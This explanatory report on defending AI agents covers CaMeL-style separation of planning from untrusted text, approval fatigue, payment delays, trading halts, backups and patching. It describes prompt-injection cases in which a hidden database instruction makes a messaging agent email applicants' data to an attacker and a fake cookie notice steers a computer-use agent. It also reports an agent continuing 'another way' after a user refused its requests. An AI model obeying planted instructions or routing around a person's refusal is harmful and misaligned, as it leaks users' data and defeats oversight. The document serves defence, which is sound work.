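The most ambitious defence against prompt injection redesigns the agent so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced such a system, CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) illustrates it with a user who wants to send Bob a meeting time and whose agent must find Bob's email address in a channel's messages.

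1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the messages. It writes a short program that will fetch the messages, extract the address and send the meeting time.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns only an address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security rules.

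An instruction hidden in the messages cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads it. The instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the rules in step 4 are necessary. One rule might forbid any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. That would block payment of a forged invoice, but it would also block payment of a genuine invoice that arrived by email, unless the user confirmed it.

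Unlike a filter, the separation doesn't need updating whenever attackers find new wording, but it makes the agent less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues' system completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on groups of agents that delegate work to each other, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up.

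| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from two older models, because the newer ones already resisted these attacks. Nobody had adapted the attacks to the newer models, so the benefit against a determined attacker could be much larger.

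The few attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, and the applicant database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent included the summary, along with the hidden instruction, in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. With that change, no attack in their test succeeded.

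On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Adding the separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the drop from CaMeL was 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

The design fits some work badly. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a website, the untrusted page has to determine the actions. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have a similar problem, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write out all the likely branches in advance. The resulting agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake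 cookie notice inside an advertisement to make it follow a branch of its own plan to a malicious website. Security rules are little help there, because a click at given coordinates might log in, delete a file or do nothing.

CaMeL's guarantees also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL lacks a general proof that its information tracking is sound, and gives examples of leaks. Nikolaou and colleagues address a narrower weakness. CaMeL checks each tool call only as it happens, so a plan may do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. Their extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can reject a plan that disconnects a machine without first getting approval, but it sometimes rejects safe plans too.

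### Approvals that people give by habit

A test by Anthropic is stronger evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. Hyrax reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% and did not get worse. Anthropic was arguing for that check, but the decline within sessions is what fatigue would produce.

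The problem is older than agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises research showing that few users read permission screens when they install an app, and that users tend to accept any dialog that looks familiar.

Users also cannot judge many approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

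Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests, after which the agent continued another way.

Asking users for permission less often should help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic cut Claude Code's requests by 84% by letting it act freely inside a sandbox. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

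*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends judging actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them, then blocking the most dangerous, allowing low-risk ones and asking a person about the rest. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible, so an agent that needed approval only for those would ask about eight times in 1,000 actions. Someone still has to classify the actions correctly, and the PocketOS deletion might have looked like routine work on a test system.

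### A 24-hour wait for payments

Suppose a small business has an agent that can pay bills, and every payment waits 24 hours before the money leaves. The owner gets a notice of each payment and can cancel it during the wait. The agent cannot shorten the wait or change where the notices go.

| Attack | What the wait achieves |
|---|---|
| An injection orders a payment to a stranger | The owner can cancel it |
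| A forged invoice gives a new account number for a real supplier | The owner can cancel it, if someone notices the new number |
| The attacker also controls the account that receives the notices | Nothing |
| The attacker copies the bank key and pays without using the agent | Nothing, unless the bank enforces the wait |
| The agent sends customer records to the attacker | Nothing, because the leak is immediate |

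The wait lets the owner stop a payment that nobody could recall once it was sent, but only if the owner looks in time. Suppose the agent can also spend no more than $2,000 a day. If the owner takes nine days to notice the attack, as the average victim of an ordinary intrusion did, eight days' worth of payments, or $16,000, will already have left. If the owner checks every day, including weekends, the loss can be zero. Without the spending limit, the attacker could take the whole balance in one payment on a Friday night and hope that nobody looks until Monday.

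A 24-hour wait on payments does no harm when a bill is due in 30 days, but it stops the agent from paying a deposit to hold a flight, buying a part for a same-day repair or paying for an online service in the middle of a task. The owner could exempt payments up to a modest sum to suppliers already on an approved list. An attacker would then try to change the account details on that list, so changes to it need the 24-hour wait too.

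### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have decades of experience pausing fast automated systems. After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges adopted rules that stop all trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index generally stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

Very short pauses can work. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. An automatic rule stopped trading in the main stock-index futures contract for five seconds. US regulators later found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that the contract's price soon began to recover. But the pause did not cover individual shares, some of which fell to a penny. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades, but nobody can undo a file leak or most cryptocurrency transfers.

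In March 2020 the 7% rule halted US stock trading on four days, and the index did not fall 13% on any of them. Nobody can tell whether it would have without the halts.

China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Traders had probably rushed to sell before the second limit closed the market.

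An agent's limits could cause similar trouble if they are predictable, since an attacker who knows that payments over $2,000 trigger a pause will send $1,999. The flash crash also suggests that a pause has to cover every route to the same harm. An exchange can do this more easily than an agent's owner because all trades in its market pass through it. For an agent, the bank or cloud provider that carries out the action is often best placed to enforce a pause. Railway, for example, allows deletions to be undone for 48 hours.

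### Backups that the agent cannot delete

A backup protects data from an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot reach it, and at PocketOS they could. Some storage services can refuse to delete a backup before a set date, even when an administrator asks. That date should be later than the owner is likely to discover an attack. Ordinary intrusions take nine days on average to discover, so keeping backups for a week would not be enough. Even a good backup lacks any changes made after it, which can be up to a day's work if backups run nightly.

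Owners also need to practise restoring the data. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by mistake. The regular backups had been failing, and nobody had seen the warnings. GitLab recovered most of the data only because an employee had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier.

### Mitigation or patching

Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, argues that organisations should measure their average time to mitigate instead of their average time to patch. Coker reports that O'Brien recommends blocking every program that is not explicitly allowed, giving each agent and token the fewest possible permissions, checking data before it leaves a device and tying each agent's actions to a named person. Defenders can do all this before anyone knows about a particular flaw.

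O'Brien cites the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that puts the average time from disclosure to exploitation at a week in 2025 and a day in 2026, and projects a minute for 2027. The projection is a weak reason to give up on patching. Attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell before its disclosure, but reports of real victims did not appear until a week after disclosure.

Testing limits how fast anyone can patch safely. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026) quotes Cloudflare on security teams that want fixes running within two hours of disclosure. If testing takes a day, they can meet that target only by skipping the tests. When Cloudflare let an AI model write some patches, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else.

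Both companies sell the kind of protection they recommend. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) argues that the architecture around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch and acknowledges that the architecture it describes consists almost entirely of Cloudflare products.

Mitigations are also software and have their own flaws. Linux Compatible reports that the OWASP Core Rule Set, a widely used collection of firewall rules, needed a security fix because attackers could use extra spaces to get malicious files past it. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* lists an additional rule for attacks that evaded the first. Anyone who can reach the server without passing through the firewall can also still exploit the original vulnerability. Cloudflare urged customers to update React immediately, even with its rules in place.

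The two approaches work much better together. In the earlier calculation, attacks start 7 days before the fix, attackers reach 10% of unpatched agents a day, and harm follows at once. If a blocking rule stops nine in ten attacks from the start and attackers find no way around it, the daily rate falls to 1%.

| Defence | Share of agents harmed |
|---|---|
| Slow patching (half-life of 43 days), no rule | 93% |
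| Instant patching, no rule | 50% |
| Slow patching with the rule | 42% |
| Instant patching with the rule | 7% |
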